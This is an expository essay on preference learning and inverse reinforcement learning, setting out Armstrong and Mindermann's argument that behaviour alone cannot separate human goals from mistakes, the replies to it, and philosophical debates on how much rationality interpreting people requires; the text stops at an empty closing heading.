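# How much rationality a preference learner must assume about humans

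## Choices, preferences and the step between them

Preference learning means inferring what people want from what they do, such as which goods they buy, which routes they drive and which answers they rate highly. Economists have worked on it since the 1930s and machine-learning researchers since about 2000, and developers now use it to help train chatbots. A preference learner, meaning any system that makes this inference, has to assume something about how well people choose. People who want coffee usually go where they can get it, but sometimes they go to the wrong place, and a learner that doesn't allow for such mistakes will treat them as preferences.

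In an essay on how such inferences go wrong, machine-learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes the person knew the opening hours will infer that they wanted a walk, because someone who knew the hours and wanted a drink would have gone somewhere else. Their other examples also involve actions that can mislead a learner about what a person wants. One person takes a drug that is well known to be useless, perhaps because of a false belief, because they picked up the wrong pill, or for the side effects. Another keeps forgetting a login password, and a learner that sees only the keystrokes may infer that the person's goal is to reset passwords.

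### Reward function, planner, policy

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, set out the missing step in a simple notation. A reward function R gives each outcome or action a number for how much the person wants it. A policy π is the full record of what the person would do in every situation, including situations that never come up. Between them stands the planner p, the process that turns the person's wants into conduct, with all its forgetfulness, false beliefs and biases. So

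planner(reward) = policy, or p(R) = π.

The learner sees at most the policy. Any pair of planner and reward function that produces that policy is a decomposition of it, and the walk to the café has at least two. One combines a wish for coffee with a planner that relies on last year's opening hours, and another combines a wish for exercise with a planner that makes no mistakes.

The difference starts to matter when a machine acts on its conclusion. Say that coffee is worth 1 to the walker and that each street walked costs 0.1 (the numbers are invented). An assistant could suggest an open café three streets away, worth 0.7 in all, or a three-street loop through the park with no café on it, worth −0.3. If the assistant believes in the wish for exercise and suggests the park, the walker ends up 1.0 worse off than necessary. This shortfall is the regret:

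regret = V(best policy for R) − V(policy followed),

where V is the total reward, counted by R, that a policy can expect to collect. Armstrong and Mindermann went on to prove that behaviour alone cannot pick out the right decomposition, however much of it the learner sees.

### One inference in two disciplines

Economists call the inference from choices to preferences revealed preference. It starts from the premise, explained in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024), that a shopper who buys one basket of goods when another was cheaper reveals a preference for the basket bought. Purchases on different days can contradict each other. For example, on Monday apples cost 2 and oranges cost 1, and a shopper pays 5 for two apples and an orange, though one apple and two oranges would have cost only 4. On Tuesday the prices swap, and the shopper pays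 5 for one apple and two oranges, though Monday's basket would have cost only 4. The shopper has revealed a preference for each basket over the other, so no utility function (the economist's term for a reward function over goods) on which more is always better can explain both days. The economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse in 1967, that if a set of purchases contains no cycle of this kind, some continuous and increasing utility function explains all of them.

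Without the requirement that utility be increasing, Dziewulski and colleagues point out, any purchases would pass the test, since a person who is indifferent between all baskets might buy anything. Even with it, the purchases reveal little more than a ranking. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) applies Afriat's theorem to infer the objective of an adversary's radar, and recovers a set of utility functions rather than a single one, because any transformation that keeps the ranking predicts the same choices. A shopper can also pass the test while making a consistent mistake, such as misreading the same label every week.

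Paul Samuelson, who began this line of work in 1938, hoped to define preferences by choices, without reference to mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists largely did not follow him. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, gives the standard objection that choices reveal preferences only to someone who also knows the chooser's beliefs. If Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado, an observer who infers that Sam likes spoonfuls of wasabi will predict Sam's later choices badly. Samuelson's modern defenders reply that defining preferences by choices lets economists stay out of psychology. That may suit the study of markets, but it does little to help a machine choose a meal Sam will like.

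In machine learning, the same inference is called inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and finds behaviour that scores well on it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, reversed this by assuming that the given behaviour is optimal and inferring the reward function from it. The behaviour is a sequence of actions, each of which changes the situation for the next, so an action may be worth taking only for what it leads to.

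Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both literatures and find that they use much the same mathematics for different purposes. Economists mostly want to forecast what people would do under an untried policy. For example, Denmark's taxes on new cars have long been among the world's highest and have varied so little that past behaviour could not show what a cut would do, so a forecast had to be based on car owners' preferences. Engineers want a reward function to train a machine on. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

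### Noisy rationality

Optimal behaviour is too much to ask of real people, who make different choices in the same situation on different days. The usual repair is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality: better options are exponentially more likely to be chosen. In symbols, the probability of an option a is

P(a) = exp(β × R(a)) / Σ exp(β × R(b)),

where the sum runs over every available option b. The number β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the person picks at random, however good or bad the options are. As β grows, the person comes ever closer to picking the best option every time.

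Suppose going out for coffee has reward 1, staying home has reward 0, and β is 1. Since exp(1) is about 2.72 and exp(0) is 1, the person goes out with probability 2.72 / 3.72, or 73 percent. Raising β to 3 makes it 95 percent. Doubling β while halving all the rewards leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a learner can infer only the product of β and the rewards from these choices.

The learner uses Bayes's rule to run the formula backwards, from choices to preferences. Suppose β is known to be 1, staying home is worth 0, and the learner starts with equal probabilities that an outing is worth 1 or −1 to this person. The probability of a single outing is 73 percent if the person likes outings and 27 percent if they dislike them, so after seeing one, the learner assigns a 73 percent probability to liking. After three outings in a row, that rises to 95 percent. If all three were trips to a café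 that the person wrongly thought was open, and the learner recorded them as walks without coffee, it now assigns a 95 percent probability to the person liking such walks, when they may not. Random slips average out over many observations but, as Armstrong and Mindermann note, a mistake that someone keeps repeating does not.

People seem to reason about one another in much this way. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) asked participants to rank 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular item. A model that inverts the formula above predicted the rankings. Taking one sweet when four other kinds were on offer is strong evidence of liking it, whereas taking a pile of four sweets over a single one is very weak evidence of liking any of the four, because almost anyone would do the same. In a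 further experiment, participants did not expect choosers to maximise perfectly. These results are evidence of what people assume about each other, and those assumptions could be wrong.

The formula also does not solve the café puzzle. Rawat and Rust explain that in the economists' derivation the chooser makes no errors, and choices look random because the observer cannot see the chooser's passing tastes. An early Bayesian version of inverse reinforcement learning treats the randomness as error. The two accounts give identical probabilities for a one-off choice, so no number of such choices can show whether an odd one reflects a hidden taste or a mistake.

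Noisy rationality is nonetheless the standard model in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers tune language models to people's comparisons of pairs of answers. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), the standard practice is to fix a single β for the noisiness of all the feedback. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a person would have to estimate the value of the options perfectly to choose exactly as the formula prescribes, which makes the formula a poor model of limited thinking.

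### What to keep and what to correct

More data may not be enough to solve this. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, explored this possibility in a thought experiment he called the "easy goal inference problem". The learner has unlimited computing power and the complete human policy, a lookup table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. It has to produce any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano regards even this problem as wide open.

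Asking the person doesn't solve the problem, because the table already contains their answer to every possible question, and answers are behaviour that can be as hasty or confused as any other. A more promising idea is to look up what the walker does on hearing that the café is closed. The walker heads for another café, so we might infer that the original walk was a mistake. That inference is sensible, but it assumes that better-informed choices show what a person really wants, and this assumption is not in the table. Someone who cancels a trip to the mountains after hearing a long account of climbing accidents may have learned something or may simply have become frightened, and the table has the same entry in both cases.

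A system meant only to imitate people doesn't need to separate their preferences from their mistakes. Its task is to match human behaviour, so if a person would mistakenly walk to a closed café, the system should too. Any gain in predictive accuracy makes it better at this task.

A system meant to do better than people needs more than an accurate model of their behavior. Christiano observes that even a perfectly accurate model would only let the machine imitate people. To improve on the walk for coffee, an assistant has to keep the person's wish for coffee and discard their mistaken belief about opening hours. It can distinguish the two only by modeling the person's errors, and Christiano calls this error model "the main affair".

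Steinhardt and Evans give an example in which accuracy favours a false model. A person does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all 100, but a couple of small errors in its details would bring it below 99, and training for accuracy alone would then select the false model. An imitator built on the false model is wrong on only one day in 100, but an assistant that maximises the reward it has inferred will look for more boring tasks.

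Imitation can fail when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot after training. The policy learned by imitation failed completely, whereas a suitably learned reward function allowed the robot to develop a new, crawling gait. Anyone who wants a machine to cope with new conditions or outdo its teachers therefore has a reason to want the reward function, but inferring it raises the problem of human mistakes.

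Christiano accepts that simple error models have been good enough in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, which people do more or less rationally. They are probably not good enough for designing a city or running a company. He also sees no principled fallback, because the human brain is most likely optimising something like reproductive success, which is not what people mean when they ask a machine for help. He doubts that a full account of human imperfection would be any easier to write down than a full account of human behaviour.

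That doubt is a judgement, and everyday life offers some evidence against it. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues observe in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* that people routinely infer one another's goals even from actions that fail. A passer-by who sees the walker rattle the café's locked door can tell what the walker wanted. The passer-by is relying on some assumption about how people choose, probably without being able to state it, but a preference learner needs that assumption spelled out. A learner that assumes people always choose well will conclude that the walker wanted to rattle a locked door, while one that assumes nothing about how people choose can't rule out any preference. The open question is which assumption about human rationality is weak enough to be true but strong enough to narrow down what people want.

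## Why behaviour alone does not separate goals from mistakes

A person offered cake and fruit takes the cake. They may have wanted the cake, or they may have wanted the fruit and given in at the last moment. Observing more of their behaviour would not be enough to tell which. Armstrong and Mindermann, like Christiano, start from a learner that already knows the person's whole policy, meaning what they would do in every situation, and that learner still cannot work out what the person wants.

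Researchers already knew of two milder forms of this problem. First, behaviour doesn't reveal the scale of the rewards, but this is harmless because the ranking is the same on any scale. Second, a single setting may leave some preferences hidden. Somebody who never comes across a pear, for example, gives no evidence about pears. If the person always chooses optimally, watching them in enough different settings solves this second problem. Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity comes from not knowing how well the person chooses, and watching them in new settings need not reduce it at all.

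### Every reward function fits

Their Theorem 1 is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner leads from the reward function to the policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy. If the person was observed taking cake, this planner has them take cake whether they love cake, love fruit or hate both. Behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward function. It can rule out planners that could never have produced it, but each remaining planner produces it for some reward function.

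Nobody thinks that people work like the planner in the proof, and it is tempting to throw it out. But the learner has seen nothing that would justify doing so. In terms of probability, how well a reward function R accounts for the policy π depends on an average over planners,

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p),

and the learner cannot compute this average without P(p), a prior view of how likely each planner is.

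The ignorance is expensive for a machine that has to act. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved a bound for a robot whose reward signal may be false in any way whatever, and Armstrong and Mindermann carry it over to preferences. Whatever policy the machine follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have:

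max over R of regret(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of regret(π′, R).

Suppose an assistant serves a person either cake or fruit on each of ten days, and rewards run from −1 to 1. The worst it can do is serve cake every day to someone for whom cake is worth −1 and fruit 1. It then collects −10 when it could have collected 10, a regret of 20. If it serves cake on seven days and fruit on three, it collects 4 from a person who likes cake and dislikes fruit, a regret of 6. If those tastes are reversed, it collects −4, a regret of 14. However the assistant divides the days, the two regrets add up to 20, so at least one of them is 10 or more. Serving each on five days gives a regret of 10 in both cases, which is the best the assistant can guarantee. Flipping a coin each day would do as well on average.

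Everitt and colleagues prove their version the same way, by pairing every reward function with its inverse. A reviewer of an early draft by Armstrong and Mindermann saw little new in this part of it, because a planner that may distort wants in any way plays the same role as a signal that may distort rewards in any way. The reviewer advised them to emphasize their other claim, that a preference for simple explanations does not help separate goals from mistakes.

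### Three degenerate decompositions

That claim starts from three decompositions that fit any policy and that nobody would accept as an account of a person. For the cake eater they look like this:

| Planner | How it chooses | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | What an assistant would serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Produces the observed policy, whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Anything |
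| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | Cake |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | Fruit |

The greedy planner's reward function gives 1 to whatever the person does in a situation and 0 to everything else, so every mistake counts as something the person wanted. A commenter on Armstrong's post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of a man who gets drunk and knocks over a friend's dresser. Under this reward function, both acts match his preferences. The anti-greedy planner has the same reward function with a minus sign, and it always picks the worst option. An assistant that accepted this explanation would try to stop the person from doing whatever they were about to do.

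All three planners contain very little information about human error. With the indifferent or the greedy planner, the person never makes a mistake, and with the anti-greedy planner, they make a mistake of the same size at every step.

### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

No-free-lunch theorems show that no learning method beats any other without assuming something about the problem, but they rarely worry anyone in practice. If a program is learning to sort pictures into two kinds, and every possible labelling is equally likely, the labels it has seen carry no information about the rest, and any method will get half of the rest wrong on average. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) attributes this to the premise that all labellings are equally likely. A learner that gives more weight to simple patterns can learn from what it has seen. Perhaps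 a preference learner could escape this problem in the same way, by choosing the simplest decomposition that fits.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the object. Any decomposition yields the policy at the cost of a few lines of code, which apply the planner to the reward function. So the policy is hardly more complex than the simplest decomposition. A few more lines turn the policy into any of the three degenerate decompositions. For the greedy planner, the reward function is a short program that runs the policy, compares the result with the action in question, and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. It follows that

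K(degenerate decomposition) ≤ K(simplest decomposition) + c,

where K is the complexity and c is the cost of those few lines. If the simplest decomposition of somebody's policy takes a billion bits and the extra lines take 300 (both numbers are invented), each degenerate decomposition takes at most a billion and 300.

A second result concerns the decomposition we are hoping to find. Put a minus sign in front of both its planner and its reward function, and the signs cancel:

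−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

If the right account of the cake eater is that they like cake, care more about their health, and give in too easily, then the flipped account is that they dislike cake, dislike being healthy even more, and fail at pursuing illness in exactly the way the first account has them failing at pursuing health. Both accounts predict the same behaviour, and the two minus signs that turn the first into the second add almost nothing to the length of the program. A machine that acted on the flipped account would work against the person on everything they care about.

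All of this depends on the programming language. Someone who already knew the right decomposition could design a language that writes it as the single symbol 0 and makes all the alternatives enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their results to "reasonable" languages, in which the few lines really are few, and concede that defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem.

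### The part without a proof

The usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves the weight of an explanation for every extra bit. An explanation of a billion and 300 bits therefore gets only 1/2^300 of the weight of one with a billion bits, though their lengths are nearly equal. If the right decomposition were the simplest of all, a learner that weights explanations this way could still settle on it and ignore the degenerate ones. To show that the learner will go wrong, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the right decomposition to be considerably more complex than the minimum.

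They call this a conjecture and give three arguments for it. One is that a reasonable account of a person contains a vast amount of detail about bias. In a well-known experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. A full decomposition has to specify how strong anchoring is for each person and each product, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

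They also argue that much of this detail is not in the policy, because people judge the same behaviour differently. In a 1984 study, American and Indian participants explained the same acts in systematically different ways. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky studied the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which many people's choices break a standard axiom of rational choice. Their participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing the case for one side. A decomposition therefore depends partly on the culture and recent history of whoever drew it up, and the chooser's policy does not contain that information. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour and have not found one.

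The early draft stated this step more formally, as an inequality about how complex human biases remain once the policy is known. The reviewer called that a strong, unjustified assumption and asked for an upper limit on the constant c. The authors' explanation persuaded the reviewer to raise the paper's score, but the published paper still has no such limit and requires only a constant that seems "intuitively low enough".

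### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, accepted Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs but disputed the conjecture. He asks us to suppose that the right decomposition is the simplest way to generate the person's policy, which is consistent with everything they prove. The degenerate decompositions would contain the policy, and the shortest way to write down the policy would be to apply the right planner to the right reward function. Each degenerate decomposition would therefore be the right one with extra steps added.

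He says none of the three arguments rules out that the right decomposition is the simplest thing that generates the behaviour. It may be hugely complex and still be the simplest, since a brain is a complex object in a complex world. It may contain more information than the policy, but so does every way of generating the policy, including the shortest. And the long failure to find it is weak evidence, because nobody has ever searched through all possible programs in order of length.

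Kokotajlo objects more broadly that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and that division has degenerate versions too. The initial conditions could be an empty void, and the only law could be that the whole history of the universe then happens. Kokotajlo asks why a preference learner can't rely on simplicity to rule out degenerate explanations if physicists can.

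Armstrong replied to the point about information with a comparison to compressed files. Suppose one file unpacks into a picture, and a second unpacks into the same picture plus another that is large and intricate. The second file has to be bigger, unless there is an easy way to compute the intricate picture from the plain one. The plain picture stands for the policy, and the intricate one for the record of how far the person falls short of their goals in each situation. Kokotajlo answered that this begs the question, because if his own view is right, there is an easy way. Armstrong granted that there might be, but took nobody having found one as evidence against it.

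Our failure to find a usable route from behaviour to biases seems to be weak evidence about whether a short one exists, because a procedure can be short and still impossible to carry out. An example is "Go through all programs in order of length until one of them prints this policy, then split it into planner and reward function". Kokotajlo therefore has the stronger argument about the conjecture, although he has not shown it to be false and doesn't claim to.

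In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong describes a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation will ever count against the angels, but they make no practical difference, because an engineer who believes in them will calculate the same orbits. Two accounts of what a person wants can also predict exactly the same behaviour, but the choice between them matters, because a machine that serves one will do very different things from a machine that serves the other.

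Kokotajlo objects that physicists want more than predictions. They also want to know what would have happened if somebody had posted the nuclear launch codes online, and under the theory of the void and the single law, nothing would have changed. But the laws of physics take each moment as input and give the next as output, so physicists have an enormous number of cases to check them against. With a person, as one commenter pointed out, we see only one policy, which the planner produces from a single reward function that we never observe. To identify the planner, we would have to see what the same person would do if they wanted different things.

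### What survives

Neither side disputes Theorem 1 or the bound on regret. The proof that degenerate decompositions are nearly as simple as possible also stands, but without the conjecture it doesn't show that a learner would choose them.

The sign flip is the more serious threat because it doesn't need the conjecture. Even if the right decomposition is the simplest way to generate the behaviour, its mirror image differs by only a couple of symbols. Kokotajlo objects that every theory in every field has such a mirror image, and simplicity works anyway. It works in other fields partly because nobody uses one half of a theory without the other. Which image is shorter can also depend on notation. Economists describe people as maximising utility, while control engineers describe a system as minimising cost. If a machine treated the cost in an engineer's description of a person as the reward function,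 it would have the flipped decomposition, and neither the behaviour nor the length of the program would reveal the error. Engineers avoid this error because they already know that costs are bad.

Repairing that one fault would take very little, perhaps only the assumption that people get what they want more often than the opposite. Armstrong estimates that two bits of information would exclude all three degenerate decompositions. He worries that hybrids would replace them, such as a planner that is indifferent on weekdays and greedy at weekends. Excluding each hybrid would take another rule, until the designers had written out the right answer by hand.

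Other rival explanations are more plausible. In the discussion under *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a commenter describes someone who drinks coffee every morning. An assistant might conclude that this person really wants to drink less and is failing to. The same person has never tried heroin, but if they did, they would go on to behave like someone who wanted it, so an assistant could also conclude that their abstinence is a mistake. Both accounts can fit everything the person does. Most of us accept the first kind of reasoning and reject the second because of what we count as irrational.

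Kokotajlo has suggested that a simplicity measure might work better if it also counted running time, since a finite brain has to compute its choices quickly. Armstrong and Mindermann had already tried this. The indifferent planner adds no running time, because it only runs the policy. The greedy planner seems to add a lot, because it runs the policy again for every action it evaluates, but a planner that can read its reward function's code can find the policy inside and run it once. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function does not help either, because one of the two is trivial in every degenerate decomposition.

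People still rely partly on simplicity when they judge each other's motives. Kokotajlo mentions a donor who gives little, does so conspicuously, and chooses ineffective causes. We could credit the donor with a deep concern for the poor and add a separate excuse for each of these facts, or we could suppose that the donor wants to look generous. Most people would find the second explanation more convincing because it is simpler. But Kokotajlo suspects that simplicity won't be enough in the end. He expects a mature science of the brain to describe many components, none of them labelled "planner" or "reward", so people will have to argue about which ones a machine should serve and which it should improve on.

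A small error in that judgement could matter a great deal. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) takes it as established that behaviour alone does not reveal preferences, and examines how much damage a nearly correct substitute for them can do. In its example, a machine controls two railway switches with four possible combined settings. People value three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, in which two trains collide, at 0. A machine that agrees with people about the first three but values the collision at 1 will bring about the collision. Cross and colleagues prove that if people regard no state of a finite world as perfect, disagreement about a single state is enough to allow a catastrophe of this kind. The proof does not establish how often a real training process would produce one.

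### Looking inside the chooser

Theorem 1 is about behaviour, and a brain contains more than behaviour. A commenter called Veedrac argues that a person who competently pursues good outcomes is surely physically different from one who incompetently pursues bad ones, even if simplicity does not distinguish two mathematical functions with opposite signs. Veedrac compares preferences to temperature, since some things are hotter than others whether our scale gives hotter things larger or smaller numbers.

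Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which a person's inner workings would reveal her goal, though her behaviour does not. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob is betting with great confidence, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and expect to lose because she has taken his confidence at face value. These opposite goals lead to the same call. If we could read Alice's program, we would see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it calls when those chances are high or when they are low.

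But we could read the program that way only if we knew that a variable labelled "probability of winning" really stood for that, and a brain has no labels. Sometimes even full knowledge of the mechanism doesn't help. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an early and informal version of the argument, Armstrong describes an agent that keeps pressing one of two buttons, changes to the other each time an outsider presses a switch, and shuts off after a large number of turns. That is its complete algorithm, and it fits three different interpretations of the switch. The switch could be like coercive brain surgery that makes the agent act against its wishes, it could be like a release from tiresome social obligations, or it could change what the agent enjoys.

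In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong replies to Veedrac that preferences are a way of interpreting an object, chosen for some purpose, rather than a fact about the object. People find one interpretation of each other natural because evolution has given them what Armstrong calls an empathy machine, which they use so easily that they apply it to the weather and conclude that Thor is angry. An artificial intelligence without that machinery could watch all the world's video, predict everyone perfectly and conclude that humans are fully rational, and Armstrong writes that it "would not be wrong". Veedrac was not persuaded, and insisted that anyone who denies that he prefers a happy life to one of pure agony is factually wrong.

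Veedrac may be right about that. But his argument relies on feelings and inner states, which a preference learner that sees only choices cannot observe. A learner that could examine the brain would still need someone to specify which states are good.

### Normative assumptions

The learner needs a belief that it cannot get from observing behaviour, about which reward functions are likely or what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, and they connect the need for it with David Hume's argument that no set of facts implies what ought to be. *The Specification Trap* (2025) applies Hume's point to current training methods. Collecting more rankings does not settle whether someone ranked one answer above another out of deep conviction, on a whim, by misreading the question, or to influence what the system does later.

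One possible normative assumption is that people are right when they express regret. Suppose the cake eater says afterwards that they should have had the fruit. Without an assumption, this remark is just more behaviour, and an anti-rational person who was delighted with the cake might say the same thing. If the learner takes regret at face value, the flipped account has to describe someone who is anti-rational about food but sincere about regret. Armstrong notes that simplicity can then begin to count against such accounts, because they describe a more complicated person. A preference for simple explanations may therefore be useful when combined with the right normative assumption.

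It is harder to say how strong the assumption has to be. Armstrong and Mindermann consider noisy rationality too strong, because it leaves no room for systematic bias, and they have found simplicity alone too weak. They hope for something in between, and the proposal to trust only easy decisions is an attempt at this. A commenter on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* suggested assuming only that people learn. A toddler who is repeatedly offered a cupcake and a cricket may eat the cricket at first and cry, but if the toddler reliably takes the cupcake by the fiftieth time, we can infer which one they like.

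*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* assumes that the chooser's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero with practice. In general, this lets an observer infer only the best action in each situation, not how the other actions compare. The observer could therefore learn that a toddler's favourite snack is cupcakes without learning what to offer when they run out.

An assumption can also be true and make no difference. Everitt and colleagues studied robots that can move to any place and may receive a false reward signal in at most two places. They constructed cases in which even a robot that allows for false signals settles in the worst place. With ten risky places, its regret per step is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

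According to Rawat and Rust, a series of results going back to 1993 shows that a person's choices are not enough to determine their rewards, beliefs and patience together, even if the person is perfectly rational. Somebody who saves nothing may care little about the future or may not expect to live long. To separate these explanations, economists often assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Sometimes they can assume the reward instead. For example, a tennis player who is serving presumably wants to win the game, and if so, the player's choice of serves reveals what they believe about the opponent.

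Armstrong has wondered whether a machine that already understood human concepts would need much more than an instruction to read the psychology literature and treat it as roughly true. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, give some reason for caution. They gave two older language models, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, papers on loss aversion, the habit of giving losses more weight than equal gains, and then offered the models a series of gambles. The text treated loss aversion as a bias, but the models copied it, and the more of it a paper reported, the more they showed in their own choices. The models also read that people would rather have 12 units of one currency than 11 units of another that was equally valuable. Anyone who valued the two currencies equally would choose the 12 units, but the models came to favour that currency. In both experiments the models were making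 their own choices, so the results don't show that they would misread somebody else's, and newer models may behave differently.

People routinely interpret one another without this difficulty, and their judgements often agree. Theorem 1 applies to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from watching behaviour. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong looks for these in what people do and don't find irrational. Nobody is shocked by a man who prefers cereal to curry in the morning and curry to cereal at lunch. If his preference changed with the last digits of his social security number, almost everyone would call it a mistake, although both would appear in his policy as choices that vary with the circumstances.

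## How rational a creature must be to have preferences at all

Several philosophers have argued that we cannot treat a creature as having beliefs and desires without also treating it as rational to some degree. If they are right, a preference learner could assume that much rationality without justification, since a creature that lacked it would have no preferences to learn. How much this helps depends on the degree of rationality required, which philosophers have put anywhere from near perfection to very little.

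### The principle of charity

The strong view grew out of the problem of translating a wholly unfamiliar language. In 1960 the philosopher W. V. Quine advised that if a translation has the speakers contradicting themselves, the translator is probably at fault. Donald Davidson extended this "principle of charity" from logic to people's beliefs in general. Many combinations of belief and desire can explain any action, as with the walk to the closed café, so an observer has to hold one steady to work out the other. Davidson therefore assumed that most of the person's beliefs are true. He wrote that to understand other people "we must count them right in most matters", a passage that Thagard and Nisbett (1983) single out for attack in *Rationality and Charity*.

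David Lewis gave the problem a form close to Christiano's in "Radical Interpretation" (1974). Lewis supposes that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and have to work out what he believes, wants and means. Two of the principles he proposes bear directly on Karl's wants. Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does (the principle of rationalisation), and they should be roughly the ones we would have had with his upbringing and evidence (the principle of charity). In the notation p(R) = π, rationalisation restricts the planner p and charity restricts the reward function R. If Karl walks to a closed café at eight in the morning, a wish for exercise would satisfy rationalisation, but charity favours a wish for coffee, because that is what most of us would have wanted in his place.

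Daniel Dennett turned charity into a method of prediction, which he called the intentional stance. *Belief and Bounded Rationality* (Jago, 2006) quotes his description of the method. We decide to treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world and its purpose, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. Dennett holds that the success of such predictions is the only test of whether something has beliefs, and that each sign of irrationality weakens our grounds for ascribing any beliefs to it.

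Davidson applied similar reasoning to preferences. He could not say what would convince us that a man preferred *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a* at the same time. In his view, we can make sense of a preference only against a background of coherent attitudes.

### What people get wrong

Thagard, a philosopher, and Nisbett, a psychologist, object that we have to find out how rational people are by studying them. They cite studies in which people reasoned poorly. In one, participants judged that a hospital with 15 births a day and a hospital with 45 were equally likely to have days with an unusual proportion of boys. But if boys and girls are equally likely, the small hospital will have more than 60 percent boys on about 15 percent of days, and the large one on about 7 percent. In another study, participants read about a particularly squalid case of someone living on welfare. Their opinion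 of welfare recipients fell by the same amount whether the researchers had described the case as typical or as highly unusual.

Davidson also maintained that people are generally right about the mental causes of their own actions. Thagard and Nisbett reply that researchers can test this by varying the causes and then asking people why they acted as they did. People in such experiments often deny real influences and cite factors that had no effect. A preference learner that asks people to explain their choices would therefore need to allow for mistakes in their explanations.

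Thagard and Nisbett consider several strengths of charity, from a warning not to assume in advance that people are irrational to a ban on ever interpreting them as irrational. They defend a version in the middle, under which we may call someone irrational only if we have an empirically supported account of what the person is doing instead of following the rules. Christiano's error model would be an account of this kind.

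Thagard and Nisbett concede that the case for charity is stronger for choices than for reasoning. We can check reasoning against the rules, but some hidden belief or desire might justify almost any choice. When participants in betting experiments bet badly, defenders of their rationality have said that they were maximising their amusement or self-esteem, not their winnings. Thagard and Nisbett accept that this may be true but want independent evidence for it. Without that evidence, the observer invents a desire to explain every mistake, as a preference learner does when it assumes that people choose perfectly.

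Assuming that people reason perfectly can lead us to invent bad wishes for them. Thagard and Nisbett point out that we will tend to attribute the harm people do to selfishness or immorality when it may be the result of poor thinking. We also lose any reason to teach them to choose better. An assistant with the same assumption would have no reason to warn the walker that the café was closed.

A defender of charity could accept all these findings. To conclude that participants misjudged the hospitals, we must assume that they understood the question, believed what the researchers told them, and were trying to answer correctly. We identify a few errors by assuming that people are otherwise largely sensible, and Davidson asked only that they be right in *most* matters. The experiments do count against the strict versions of charity, including Dennett's procedure if we follow it to the letter.

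Stephen Stich pressed this point with the example of a vendor who gives a customer the wrong change. A rational agent with the beliefs the vendor ought to have would not do that. Dennett replied that the mistake was a malfunction, so there is nothing for beliefs and desires to explain. Jago thinks this reply may work for the vendor but not for a chess player who overlooks a winning series of moves. The player knows the rules and can see the board, so Dennett's method predicts the winning moves. But the player had too little time to look that far ahead, which is a good explanation for missing them.

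For such cases, Dennett advises starting from perfect rationality and revising downwards. Jago could find no satisfactory way of doing this. For example, we can't simply remove every belief that takes more than a set number of reasoning steps to reach, because a mathematician who has spent months on one theorem will have followed very long chains of reasoning in that field and may miss much shorter ones elsewhere.

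Stich, by contrast, thought we can comfortably describe people as having beliefs and desires unless they make errors we can't imagine making ourselves. This is probably close to what people do, but it is of little use to a machine that doesn't make human errors, because somebody would have to write down which errors people can imagine making. Dennett doubted that anyone could draw such a line in a principled way, and asked what would guide our choice of a minimum standard below perfection.

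### Between perfection and nothing

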